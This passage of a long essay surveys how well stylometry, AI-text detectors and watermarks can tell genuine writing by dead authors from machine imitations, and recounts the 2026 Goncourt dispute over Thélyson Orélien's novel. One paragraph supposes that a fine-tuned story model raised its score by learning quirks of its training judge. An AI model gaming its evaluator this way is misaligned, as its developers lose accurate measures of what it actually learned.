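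### Deliberate imitation

Nearly all of these methods assume that people write as they normally do, and imitators break that assumption. Mosteller and Wallace did not have this problem, since neither Hamilton nor Madison was trying to pass for the other. Laramée mentions a study, led by the stylometrist David Holmes, of documents written by either an American Civil War soldier or his widow, who may have copied his style on purpose. A widow who has read her husband's letters for years could pick up habits that a stranger would miss.

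Kestemont and colleagues say only that common words are relatively resistant to imitation. That caution seems right, because a forger can learn which words stylometrists count and count them too. Stropkay and colleagues expect that language-model methods may be easier to fool than traditional ones, because they respond to any regularity in the text, including the conspicuous ones that an imitator copies first.

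Among these studies, the best evidence on this point comes from horror stories in the tradition of H.P. Lovecraft, whose followers have imitated his style since his lifetime. Organisers of a 2014 competition in authorship verification included 200 problems based on such stories, and every entrant struggled with them. Nagy later tested two versions of the impostors method on these problems. His own version, set to answer only when the evidence was strong, never accepted a story by the wrong author. Judging by his figures, however, it recognised only about 8 per cent of the genuine matches among the problems it answered, so its perfect record is based on a handful of cases. An updated version of Kestemont and colleagues' program recognised about 45 per cent, but nearly one in seven of the matches it accepted was false.

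These were published writers working in a shared style, and most were probably not trying to be mistaken for one another. A determined forger would presumably be harder to detect. With the stricter setting, a match is still fairly good evidence that the named author wrote the story, but a failure to match is almost no evidence against it, because more than nine in ten of the genuine stories also failed.

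## Tests of stylometry on machine-made imitations

Verification programs had difficulty telling Lovecraft's stories from those of his human imitators, even though the imitators have habits of their own. Language models also leave habitual patterns in their writing, and researchers have so far found their imitations easier to detect. In nearly all the published tests, though, researchers produced the imitations by prompting a model, so the results apply best to fakes made quickly.

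### Whitman and Wordsworth

Alsadhan (2026), in *Decoding AI Authorship*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro write poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth. Each model wrote 300 poems per poet, from a one-sentence prompt giving the poet's name and a theme from his genuine poems. Alsadhan then collected 300 genuine poems by each poet and trained classifiers, programs that learn categories from labelled examples, to tell them apart from the imitations, one model at a time. Some classifiers used the full text of each poem, some used its word frequencies, and some used only eight numbers per poem.

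The first of the eight numbers is perplexity, as measured by GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model that wrote none of the poems. Three more come from readability formulas (Flesch Reading Ease, Flesch-Kincaid and Gunning Fog), which use features such as sentence length to estimate how hard a text is to read. The other four come from LIWC, software that scores wording for analytical thinking, confidence, personal openness and emotional tone.

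The table gives the percentage of poems that each classifier put in the right group. Guessing would score 50.

| Poet | Model | Full text | Eight numbers | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | GPT-4o | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.2 |
| Whitman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.4 | 96.0 | 89.4 |
| Whitman | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.7 | 94.2 | 84.1 |
| Wordsworth | GPT-4o | 90.2 | 88.6 | 81.5 |
| Wordsworth | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.8 | 95.4 | 92.1 |
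| Wordsworth | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.1 | 93.7 | 85.7 |

Classifiers using the eight numbers did nearly as well as those using the full text, and better than those using word frequencies in every row of the table. GPT-4o's imitations of Wordsworth were the hardest to detect, and probably harder than the table shows. The full-text classifier recognised 92.0 per cent of the genuine poems and 78.6 per cent of the imitations. With equal numbers of each, its overall accuracy would be about 85 per cent, so at least one of the published figures must be wrong.

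Alsadhan concludes that perplexity separated the two groups best, as one would expect. A model builds a poem from tokens it rates as probable, and another model trained on similar text will tend to rate them as probable too. Poets more often choose words that a model would not have predicted. The next table gives the median perplexity of each group of poems, with the width of the middle half of the scores in brackets.

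| Who wrote the poems | Whitman | Wordsworth |
|---|---|---|
| The poet | 82 (49) | 111 (53) |
| GPT-4o | 59 (29) | 62 (32) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69 (35) | 100 (47) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 (23) | 111 (33) |

GPT-4o and Gemini fit the explanation, but Claude does not. Its medians match both poets almost exactly, but the classifiers detected its poems more often than the other models'. The figures in brackets may partly explain this, because Whitman's poems range from quite predictable to very strange, while Claude's stay near the middle. Perplexity was the most useful of the eight measures in only two of the six pairings, GPT-4o's Whitman and Gemini's Wordsworth, while emotional tone or analytical wording was most useful in the other four. In a parallel test on tweets in the manner of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, perplexity was the most useful in five of six pairings.

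Wordsworth's poems differed most from the imitations in personal openness, which LIWC calls "Authentic". The genuine poems had a median score of 26 out of 100, while the three models' poems had medians between 78 and 91. The imitations may have scored higher because critics so often describe Wordsworth as a poet of personal feeling. GPT-4o's and Claude's imitations of both poets were also more cheerful than the originals, which Alsadhan attributes to training on human preferences.

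These classifiers separated human poems from machine poems, which is a different task from verifying an author. They would presumably have grouped a genuine Coleridge poem with Wordsworth's. Each classifier was also trained and tested on imitations from the same model, but a checker seldom knows which model a forger used. The three models are at least two generations old and were given only the poet's name, so a forger today could use a newer model and a more detailed prompt.

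### Hemingway and Shelley

The experiment with Ernest Hemingway and Mary Shelley in *Beyond the surface* used longer texts, stories that averaged between 1,400 and 2,000 words. GPT-4o came much closer to Hemingway's sentence length than to Shelley's. Sentences in *The Old Man and the Sea* average 14 words, and the imitations of Hemingway came within about a word of that. Sentences in *Frankenstein* average 42 words, but the imitations of Shelley never averaged more than 20.

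GPT-4o's imitations reversed the difference in vocabulary between Shelley and Hemingway. The study measured the number of different words per hundred words of text, averaged over thousand-word stretches. Shelley scores 44 and Hemingway, who repeats words more often, scores 35. When the prompt only named the author, the imitations scored 46 for Shelley and 48 for Hemingway. When the prompt included a long sample, they scored 39 and 43, so the imitation Hemingway still had the richer vocabulary. Readers would probably never notice this error, though they would notice Hemingway's short sentences at once.

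The study also cut all the texts into 500-word passages and trained a program to assign each to one of seven sources (the two novelists and five kinds of GPT-4o story). The program was right 80 to 84 per cent of the time, depending on the features used, and recognised nearly all the genuine passages. It had the most trouble with the Hemingway imitations that GPT-4o wrote from a sample.

The near-perfect score on genuine passages is limited evidence that the program can identify an author, because each author's passages all came from one book. The program may have learned to recognise *Frankenstein* rather than Mary Shelley's style in general. Someone checking a supposedly lost Shelley story needs a program that would also identify *The Last Man* as hers.

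### A hundred Amazon reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara used much newer models, and their question was closer to verification. They asked whether a machine's imitation is as similar to a reviewer's work as another review by the same person would be. To measure similarity they used LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts, which turns each text into a list of numbers in such a way that texts by one person get similar lists. If two reviews have the lists a and b, the distance between them is

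distance = 1 − (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of a. Identical lists have a distance of 0.

To find a dividing line, the researchers took 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and as many pairs by different people, and repeated this ten times with fresh pairs. Reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and reviews by different people 0.371. The line that best separated the two groups was at 0.2648. Some pairs still fall on the wrong side of it, but LUAR places a random same-author pair closer together than a random different-author pair about 96 per cent of the time.

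The researchers then gave each model three reviews by one person and asked it to review a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its distance from the reviewer's texts was below 0.2648. No imitation by GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro or DeepSeek 3.2 passed. The pass rate was 1.5 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 2.5 per cent for Claude Opus and 32.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.

Apart from Gemini, the models had average distances between 0.38 and 0.49, so their imitations were, on average, further from the reviewer than a random stranger's review would have been. This is probably because each model has its own style. When Gupta and Ishihara mapped the reviews, those from the GPT models, DeepSeek and Grok formed groups largely separate from the human reviews, whichever reviewer the model was imitating. More detailed instructions about style hardly helped, and they made Grok's imitations clearly worse.

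Gemini's reviews were close to the reviewers' own, but largely because they contained the reviewers' sentences. They included 743 exact sentence matches with the samples, compared with 58 among the reviewers' own texts, and there were still 690 when the prompt forbade copying. Elsewhere Gemini changed a word or two, as when it replaced "fitbit" with "the developers" in a reviewer's sentence, "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part". Any program that compares wording will place a copied sentence close to the original, so a short distance alone can't distinguish good imitation from copying.

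The pass mark was also generous. Gupta and Ishihara chose these 100 reviewers for their unusual consistency, and the six selected reviews by each were only 0.13 apart on average. An imitation at a distance of 0.25 would have passed despite being well outside the reviewer's own range.

### Six verification programs

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, tested imitations against the kind of method a forensic linguist might use in court. The imitated writers were 46 people who had donated text messages, 60 Twitter users, and 76 Enron employees whose emails became public after the company collapsed. GPT-4o received samples of one person's writing and rewrote someone else's text to match. The researchers tried four prompting methods, ranging from one sentence to an elaborate multi-stage procedure, and none was consistently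 better than the others.

Six verification programs, including LUAR and a version of the impostors method, then scored the results. Zeng and Nini converted each score into the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, where a positive number is evidence for the claimed author and a negative number is evidence for somebody else. The great majority were negative. One program, AdHominem, gave scores near zero, which are inconclusive.

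LUAR and another program, STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by the wrong person. On the emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69 per cent higher for the imitations than for genuine emails by other employees. Since a rejection rate can't exceed 100 per cent, LUAR must have rejected at most 59 per cent of those genuine emails and accepted at least two in five of them as the target's own.

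Zeng and Nini found a plausible cause. GPT-4o's texts used a wider range of words and were less repetitive than those written by people, who each reuse the same words and phrases. They suspect that LUAR and STAR are partly detecting machine writing. If so, a rejection may mean only that a machine produced the wording, and the programs would have some of the same limits as an AI-text detector. The same doubt applies to the distances Gupta and Ishihara measured, since they used LUAR.

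By contrast, the impostors method and LambdaG, a program that ignores content words and models only grammar, were slightly worse at rejecting the imitations than at rejecting genuine texts by the wrong person. They occasionally accepted GPT-4o's imitations as genuine. These two methods may come closer to testing authorship itself.

Overall, the programs were least confident about emails and most confident about tweets, although LambdaG did about equally well on all three kinds of text. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models imitated emails and news better than blogs and forum posts. But Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target within a group, so each group's result depends heavily on one piece of writing. Deliberate attempts to defeat verification programs have succeeded much more often, with rates of up to 78 per cent for impersonation in work that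 Gupta and Ishihara cite.

### Clustering by model

A model has a detectable style even when it isn't imitating anyone. O'Sullivan (2025), in *Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing*, applied Burrows's Delta to 250 short stories by paid volunteers, 80 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 50 by Meta's Llama 3. Each story continued one of two premises about a person who creates an artificial human. When compared on only the 100 most common words, each model's stories clustered together, while the human stories were widely spread. GPT-4's stories clustered more tightly than GPT-3.5's, a few of which fell among the human stories.

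O'Sullivan reads the wide spread of the human stories as evidence of the richness of human style. But those stories came from many people, and each model is a single source. If one volunteer had written eighty of the stories, they would probably have clustered too. A more cautious reading is that Delta groups a language model's stories as it would those of one author with steady habits. The stories had between 150 and 500 words, which is too short for Delta to reveal much about any one of them, so the pattern depends on having many stories. O'Sullivan warns against using the method to accuse individual students of cheating.

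Naming an author in the prompt moves a model's writing part of the way towards that author. In the cluster analysis in *Beyond the surface*, the imitations of Hemingway grouped together, as did those of Shelley, but both groups stayed apart from the genuine novels. The model that wrote a text therefore affected its use of common words more than the imitated author did.

An imitation can therefore convince readers and still fail verification. Readers respond to conspicuous features, such as Hemingway's short sentences, which models reproduce best. Verification programs measure many small habits at once, and the model leaves most of these close to its own default. Human impostors make the same mistake. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and sent emails in her name to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used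 semicolons and copied the habit, but forensic linguists saw that he placed them differently within sentences.

The evidence about readers and the evidence about verification programs come from separate experiments. Neither Gupta and Ishihara nor Zeng and Nini showed their imitations to readers, and the researchers who tested readers did not run verification programs on the same texts. Gupta and Ishihara suggest, however, that fooling a reader is much easier than fooling a program.

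Clustering by model is useful when a suspect source has produced many texts. Alsadhan reports about 7,400 different words in Whitman's 300 poems and about 3,300 in Claude's 300 imitations, which are nearly as long in total. Within single texts, however, Zeng and Nini found that the machine's vocabulary was the more varied. Both findings could hold if a model avoids repeating words within a text but reuses the same words from one text to the next. The limited vocabulary would then show only across a collection, so a checker would have much more to work with if someone published twenty "lost letters" by Lewis than if they published one. The 811 videos on the "C.S. Lewis Sermons" channel would be a good collection to test.

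### From reviewers to famous authors

Gupta and Ishihara's threshold of 0.2648 applies to Amazon reviews of about 700 words. To judge whether an essay is by Virginia Woolf, a checker would have to find a new threshold, using pairs of her own essays and pairs that combine one of hers with one by a contemporary. LUAR was trained on text from Reddit and might not separate two English essayists of the 1920s well.

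When prompted, a model may also imitate a famous author such as Woolf more closely than an Amazon reviewer. Its training data includes Woolf's books and a great deal of writing about her, but for the reviewer it has only the samples in the prompt. Programs could still distinguish imitations of Whitman, Wordsworth, Hemingway and Shelley from genuine work, although that task was easier than verification.

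A model imitating Woolf could reproduce her sentences from its training data or from samples it was given, and those sentences could make a stylometric test match the text to her. Because her works are searchable, a checker could search for every sentence, remove the ones she wrote and run the test again on the rest before trusting a match. If the match disappears, it came from the copied sentences.

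Five of the six models found consistent reviewers easier to imitate, and consistency would probably also help someone forging a famous author. But it also makes an author's letters easier to verify, because the genuine ones are similar in style and a fake has to match them more closely. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Fine-tuned imitations

Fine-tuned imitations are harder to detect than prompted ones, because fine-tuning removes much of the default style that seems to have made the prompted imitations detectable. AI-text detectors miss nearly all of them. If LUAR and STAR work partly by detecting machine writing, their good results against GPT-4o may not hold for fine-tuned imitations either.

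Nobody appears to have published a test of authorship verification on essays by a model fine-tuned on one dead author, though several studies come close. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested excerpts from fine-tuned models on readers and detectors, not on verification programs, and the excerpts imitated living authors and ran to 450 words at most. Pawlowski and Walkowiak (2026) summarised twentieth-century French stories of about 20,000 characters each, a suitable length, and had five models write new stories from the summaries. However, they relied on prompting and covered a broad range of authors. Stropkay and colleagues did train models on single dead authors, but used them to identify the authors of existing books, not to write new ones.

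The nearest attempt is *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, by Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025). They trained a small model to write stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the styles of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Thomas Hardy, using one novel by each as the standard. They first built a program, which they call a judge, to score how similar two passages are in style. During training, the model wrote stories, the judge scored them, and high-scoring ways of writing became more likely. The finished model averaged 0.893 out of 1 across the four authors.

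That score is weak evidence that the stories would pass verification, because it comes from the same judge used in training. A model trained this way can raise its score by learning quirks of the judge that have nothing to do with Dickens. The judge gave an average of 0.68 to two genuine passages from different books by one author, so the imitations seem to have scored higher than real Dickens would, which hints at this problem. However, the researchers rescaled the judge's scores before using them, so the two numbers may not be comparable. They had also trained the judge partly on passages in which another model had rewritten some of the sentences, which may have made it unusually likely to accept machine prose.

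Verification programs might well do poorly in an independent test. Even Stropkay and colleagues' small models learned the function-word patterns of most of their authors, and these patterns are a large part of what verification measures. A much larger model, fine-tuned on the same books, could presumably learn to reproduce the patterns as well as recognise them. It would still have to keep them consistent over a whole essay, and no one has measured how much they would drift.

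The test would also need genuine essays, to measure how often the programs reject Woolf's own work. The researchers could easily leave some of her essays out of the fine-tuning, but the underlying model was probably already trained on them. If it reproduced parts of them, the test would measure memorization as well as imitation. Unpublished pages would be the safest comparison, as in experiments with human readers.

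## Tools that detect machine-written text

A positive result from an AI-text detector can rule out an author who died long ago, even though the detector does not identify who wrote the text.

### What the date of death settles

If a machine composed an essay that carries Virginia Woolf's name, she did not write it, because she died in 1941, before any machine could compose one. The same reasoning applies to C.S. Lewis, Neville Goddard and anyone else who died before about 2020, when only a few people had access to models that wrote fluent prose. It fails for Daniel Dennett, who died in 2024 and could have asked a chatbot to draft something in his last year.

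A clean result proves very little, since a human forger would pass, and Pangram missed nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models.

Signs of machine writing suggest a false attribution only if the machine composed the text, rather than translating or tidying it. A detector's score is also weaker than proof. If the software often flags genuine letters from the 1940s, a flag on a supposed Lewis letter is weak evidence. For dead authors, the most important number is therefore the false positive rate on writing like theirs, which researchers have measured less than any other.

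### Probability tests

The simplest detectors classify a text as machine-written if its perplexity is low enough. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) includes one such detector among its benchmarks, with Meta's Llama 3 as the scoring model.

Because the detector does not have the prompt, a machine's text on an odd subject can look human to it. For example, a request for a letter from Screwtape makes "Wormwood" a likely word, but the detector would score the letter without that request.

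Two-model tests try to correct for this. One model, the observer, measures how surprising the actual words are. A second model, the performer, predicts what could come next at each point, and the observer measures how surprising those predictions are. The score is

score = average surprise of the actual words / average surprise of the performer's predictions

where the surprise of a token is −ln p, and p is the observer's probability for it. Suppose the predictions average 3.0. A machine's text might average 2.7, for a score of 0.9, while a person writing on the same subject might average 3.3, for a score of 1.1. (These numbers are invented.) A strange subject tends to raise both averages, so it mostly cancels out. The peer-review study used Falcon-7B as the observer and its chatbot version as the performer.

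### Trained classifiers

The leading commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, are neural networks trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. A network trained this way can learn the wrong difference. If the human examples were mostly novels and the machine examples mostly business emails, it could score well by recognising emails.

Pangram's makers pair each human text with a closely matching one written by a language model, to keep the detector from relying on subject matter to tell them apart. They then find human texts that the detector wrongly flags, create counterparts for those too, and retrain it on these harder pairs to reduce false positives.

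Pangram scores the segments of a long text separately before it produces an overall label. A result of "90 per cent AI" from such a tool may therefore mean that the software labelled 90 per cent of the text as AI, or that it has 90 per cent confidence in its overall label. People who post screenshots of these results rarely explain which.

Testing a classifier on a dead author's published work can make it look more reliable than it is. A detector might correctly label all of Virginia Woolf's published essays as human, for example, because those widely available essays were among the human examples in its training. An unpublished letter would be a harder test.

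### Error rates

Detection companies advertise near-perfect accuracy. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) cites announcements in which Pangram claimed 99.98 per cent accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero claimed an average of 99.76 per cent.

Independent tests of these tools have been mostly favourable. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested detectors on 200 human texts from RAID, a large public benchmark, and 200 abstracts, encyclopedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles newly generated by recent models. GPTZero and Pangram classified all 400 correctly. However, a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of human texts would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them, and confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take tens of thousands of texts. The machine texts were also in the models' ordinary style, which is the easiest to detect.

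*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) has a better test of false positives. It used application essays that students submitted before the release of ChatGPT, so almost any flag could be treated as an error. Both detectors rarely labeled these essays "AI". Each also has a "mixed" label for texts that appear partly machine-written, and errors rose when this label was counted as a sign of AI use. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence results raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

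Pangram and GPTZero also disagree more often than their test scores would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared them on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group as human and 10 of the second as AI or mixed. At least one detector was wrong on each of those 118 articles, but the comparison can't show which. The detectors probably disagree more on real articles because these pass through reporters, editors and software, while test sets tend to contain texts written entirely by a person or entirely by AI.

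A confident "AI" label from a good classifier is fairly strong evidence that a modern English text of reasonable length is machine-written. A "mixed" label is much weaker evidence, and a "human" label is only weak evidence against a careful forgery. It is less clear how far this applies to an essay supposedly written in 1935, because the evidence comes from college applications and newspaper articles, which differ in style from Woolf's prose.

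### Where old texts go wrong

Probability tests can mistake famous works for machine-written text. If a model has memorised a passage and gives each token a probability of 0.95, the passage has a perplexity of 1/0.95, or about 1.05. In Alsadhan's experiment, the median perplexity of the machine-made poems was between 59 and 111. A simple test would therefore rate the memorised passage as far more machine-like than typical machine-written text. Two-model tests may have the same problem, because the two averages they compare both fall towards zero, which makes their ratio unstable.

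The low perplexity of famous text does no harm when the whole text is famous, since anyone can search for it. It matters more for a genuine unknown letter that quotes famous words, because the quotations can make the letter look machine-written. Suppose Lewis wrote a letter of 300 tokens, half in his own words with a perplexity of 80 and half quoted from the King James Bible with a perplexity of 1.05. The average surprise is (4.38 + 0.05)/2, or about 2.2, which gives the whole letter a perplexity of about 9. The checker should remove the quotations and score the rest, as in a stylometric test.

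Publishers and enthusiasts can now use language models to translate an author's letters, modernise old spelling or clean up a bad scan. A detector may correctly flag the resulting edition, but this doesn't show that the letters are fake, even if the author died before language models existed, because the author still composed them.

A checker needs a tool that can distinguish text a machine composed from text it only polished. Conferences that let reviewers polish their reviews with AI but not generate them need roughly the same tool, and according to the peer-review study, such policies are currently not enforceable. The practical solution is to find the text in its original language, or in an edition printed before language models existed.

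Perplexity is unreliable for short passages because it is based on an average over few tokens. If the surprise of individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, a plausible figure, and the tokens are treated as independent, the average over N tokens has an uncertainty of about 3/√N. For a quotation of 30 tokens, that is 0.55, so a measured perplexity of 60 is compatible with anything from about 35 to 104. For an essay of 3,000 tokens, the range is 57 to 63. In Alsadhan's figures, Whitman's median was 82 and GPT-4o's imitation of Whitman had a median of 59, a gap that would be too small to detect in the quotation but large enough to detect in the essay. Classifiers don't average in the same way, but they also have less evidence in a short passage.

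Detection is also less certain in languages other than English. Models are usually trained on less text in those languages, and a probability test that works in English may need a new threshold in French and another in Latin. Pangram's maker acknowledges that a text's language can affect the software's false positive rate. This became important in the autumn of 2026, when Pangram flagged a French novel by a Haitian writer.

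### Watermarks

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's maker puts into its output so that it can be recognised later. Google's SynthID-Text is the best-known version for prose. A simplified account of how it works goes like this:

1. The model calculates the probabilities of the possible next tokens as usual.
2. The program combines a secret key with the few tokens just before this point, and uses the result to assign every possible next token a 0 or a 1. The assignment looks random to anyone without the key.
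3. The program draws two candidate tokens according to the model's probabilities. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, the 1 wins. If they are equal, it picks either at random.
4. The winner joins the text, and the program repeats the process with a fresh assignment of 0s and 1s.
5. To check a suspect text, someone with the key works out the number for each token and takes the average.

The real system runs many such contests for each token. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still wins with the model's original probability, so readers shouldn't notice any loss of quality.

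A person who has never seen the key will pick tokens whose values average 0.5. In the simplified version, watermarked text could average up to 0.75, because the chance that both candidates have a 0 is one in four. The average is lower when the wording is predictable. If "Wormwood" has a probability of 0.9, both candidates will usually be "Wormwood", so choosing between them has no effect, and the expected value is only about 0.55. A model that recites a memorised passage therefore leaves almost no watermark in it.

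Suppose that the tokens of a watermarked text have an average score of 0.6, while human writing is expected to average 0.5. Chance variation in the average has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, where N is the number of tokens. For 1,000 tokens that is 0.016, so the text is more than six standard deviations above 0.5, which human writing would reach less than once in a billion times. For a quotation of 30 tokens, human writing would average 0.6 or higher about one time in seven.

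These false positive rates are calculated rather than estimated from a sample of essays, which makes watermarks very attractive for checking old texts. The 0s and 1s don't depend on style, so a watermark detector would be no more likely to flag a passage by Trollope than a text message.

Editing weakens the pattern. Changing a token changes its number and the numbers of the next few tokens, which depend on it. If each number depends on the token itself and the four before it, and an editor changes one token in ten, about 59 per cent of the tokens keep their original numbers (0.9⁵). The average in the example falls from 0.6 to about 0.56, which is still strong evidence over 1,000 tokens but can't be distinguished from chance in a single paragraph. A complete rewrite or a translation removes essentially all of the pattern.

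The larger limitation of watermarking is that the model's maker has to take part. Google can watermark its own chatbot's output, but not the output of other companies' models. Anyone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and a forger who fine-tunes such a model on Lewis's writing would have no reason to add one. The absence of a watermark is therefore almost no evidence that a text is genuine. If a text does have one, that is excellent evidence that a particular company's model produced the words, though they could still be a translation of a real letter.

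### The Goncourt dispute

The most public test of a detector score so far involved a living author. In 2026 Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian, published *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It Was Either That or Die"), a novel about a man who flees Haiti and makes his way to Canada. It became a bestseller in France and reached the first selection for the Prix Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize.

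On 21 September an anonymous X account with 92 followers claimed that AI had written almost all of the book, citing screenshots from Pangram. *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box* (de Vignemont, 2026) describes how newsrooms then ran the novel through other detectors and got conflicting results. Samuel Fitoussi, a columnist at the conservative newspaper Le Figaro, eventually admitted to being one of the people behind the account. De Vignemont argues that they had a political interest in bringing down a Black immigrant author. Fitoussi denies this and says he was defending the trust between authors and readers. Their motives are open to criticism, but they don't affect whether Pangram's score was right.

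Orélien denied using AI to write the novel, called the campaign racist, and promised a file that would prove his authorship. Franceinfo's *L'écrivain Thélyson Orélien accusé d'avoir utilisé une IA* reported that Philippe Claudel, the president of the Goncourt Academy, at first urged great caution. But on 25 September, four days after the post, the Academy removed the book, citing "credible researchers and journalists" who had concluded that AI had very largely produced it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top French literary prize drops novel over AI allegations* pointed out that nobody had conclusively established this. Newspapers had meanwhile found that Orélien had copied from other writers in columns and fiction published years earlier.

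The strongest objection to the score was that Pangram might have mistaken the oral rhythms and repetitions of Haitian French for signs of machine writing. Cordingley (2026) reports in *Ghostwriting or Genius?* that Benoît Raphaël, a French AI specialist, tested this by running chapters from a handful of Haitian novels through Pangram, along with samples of Orélien's own poetry, prose and criticism from before 2023. The software labelled all of it human. The test was small but appropriate, because it compared the suspect text with genuine writing of the same sort. Anyone using a detector on a supposed Lewis letter should likewise test it first on real letters by Lewis and his contemporaries.

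Orélien might have defended himself by showing when he wrote the novel. His French publisher, Grasset, said that he began it in 2017 and finished a draft in 2019, before such tools were on sale. A file provably from 2019 would have outweighed any detection score. But Glorieux (2026) reported in *Allégations d'IA* that by 17 October Orélien had given up trying to document the novel's origins. That alone proves nothing, since people lose old files.

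Thélyson Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, which had defended him until then, commissioned an outside analysis of all the versions of his novel. On 21 October, Boréal announced that the metadata of some documents (technical information stored alongside the text) contained tags that indicate the use of AI. It said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. Il Post's *L'editore di Thélyson Orélien, scrittore al centro di un discusso caso sull'AI* (2026) reports that Boréal could not establish how, or how much, he had used AI. Orélien had already admitted using chatbots for some research, which might account for some of the tags. *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (Legouge, 2026) also describes the traces as a new kind of evidence that doesn't show exactly what the AI did.

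Orélien still maintained the next day that he had written the book, according to RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026). A day later Claudel defended the exclusion by saying that the results had converged regardless of the detector (RTL, *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, 2026). This is hard to reconcile with the conflicting results that journalists reported in September, unless Claudel had seen different tests.

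The metadata makes it much more likely that AI played some part in the novel, as the accusers said. It does not establish the Academy's stronger claim that AI had very largely produced it, which still depends mostly on detectors. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that even Pangram's designer, who was sure the text contained AI writing, conceded that a statistical analysis leaves some uncertainty. The score was a good reason to ask Orélien for his drafts, but the Academy announced a conclusion first, and the stronger evidence came almost four weeks later, from his publisher.

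The Academy had also put the other fifteen novels in the selection through Pangram. Claudel said that they passed easily, apart from "a few ridiculous dregs", and did not name the books concerned. On 3 November the prize went to Philippe Jaenada for a novel whose title translates as *The Unknown Woman from Quai de Javel*. The next day, Jaenada said on the radio that he had used AI in writing it, to "play with the reader" (Euronews, *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel*, 2026). His book was presumably among the fifteen, so either the AI passages were some of the dregs or the software missed them. The Academy seems to tolerate a little AI and exclude a lot, so its decisions depend on the proportion of machine writing in a book. That proportion is much harder to establish than whether AI was used at all, because detectors make most of their mistakes with the "mixed"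 label, and the metadata could not settle it either.

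## Tracing a text to its source

Someone checking an essay attributed to Virginia Woolf cannot ask her for drafts, so they have to look for its history in print and in archives. It makes sense to start with the easy checks that can confirm an author and search for anachronisms last, because that search can only rule an author out.

### The earliest appearance

A checker begins by looking for the oldest copy of the words, under anybody's name, in digitised books, newspapers and dated posts. An old copy can rule out a machine, since a chatbot can't have written a sentence that was in print in 1950. It can also point to the real author. One of the best-known false Lewis quotations is that you do not have a soul but are one, and that you have a body. In *Top 10 Lines Falsely Attributed to C. S. Lewis* (Christianity Today, 2017), O'Flaherty traced the idea to an 1867 book by George MacDonald,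 whom Lewis admired. He also found an 1892 article that credits MacDonald with almost the modern wording. Lewis was born in 1898, so he could have repeated the line but can't have invented it.

A checker can find only the earliest surviving, searchable copy of a text, so the true author often remains uncertain. The C.S. Lewis Foundation's *Quotes NOT by C.S. Lewis* traces the saying that integrity is doing the right thing when no one is watching to Charles Marshall, who published something similar in 2003. But O'Flaherty also found a 1996 speech in which the politician J.C. Watts defined character in much the same way, so Marshall probably wasn't the first.

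Several lines falsely attributed to Lewis come from *Shadowlands*, a 1993 film in which Anthony Hopkins plays him. The screenwriter, William Nicholson, wrote one of them, "We read to know we are not alone". O'Flaherty pointed out to Religion Unplugged that the Lewis in the film is quoting a student, who is quoting his own father.

O'Flaherty told Christianity Today that he had traced many false Lewis quotations to books and articles from before the internet. A post on Oxford University Press's blog argues that a false attribution once had to get into print to spread widely, whereas now one careless tweet is enough. The humility line suggests how a book can give rise to a false quotation. Rick Howard and Jamie Lash summed up Lewis's view just before quoting him, and a reader taking notes could easily have copied both sentences under Lewis's name. A book that credits a line to Lewis without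 a reference is therefore weak evidence that he wrote it. Even someone who has read widely in Lewis can miss a false quotation. O'Flaherty had read nearly all of Lewis's works by 2010, when a scholar told him that a quotation on his own blog was false.

### The exact citation

The next step is to find a title and page number and read the page. This can settle whether the author wrote the words, and it often shows that they meant something different in context. In June 1963 Lewis wrote to Mary Willis Shelburne that "there are better things ahead than any we leave behind". People share the line (usually with "far, far" added) as encouragement about the future, but in the letter Lewis is challenging her fear of dying.

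John Steinbeck supposedly said that socialism never took root in America because the poor see themselves as "temporarily embarrassed millionaires". Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Fake quotations* traces the line to a 1960 issue of *Esquire*, where Steinbeck made fun of the comfortable, middle-class Communists he had known and wrote that "everyone was a temporarily embarrassed capitalist". The wording is similar, but the passage does not mention the poor.

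### A line attributed to Hannah Arendt

A passage about lying has gone viral under the name of Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote *The Origins of Totalitarianism* and died in 1975. It begins with the claim that constant lying is meant to make people believe nothing at all, and ends with the warning that one can do anything with such a people. Berkowitz (2024), in *On Fake Hannah Arendt Quotations*, looked for its source on behalf of the Hannah Arendt Center at Bard College.

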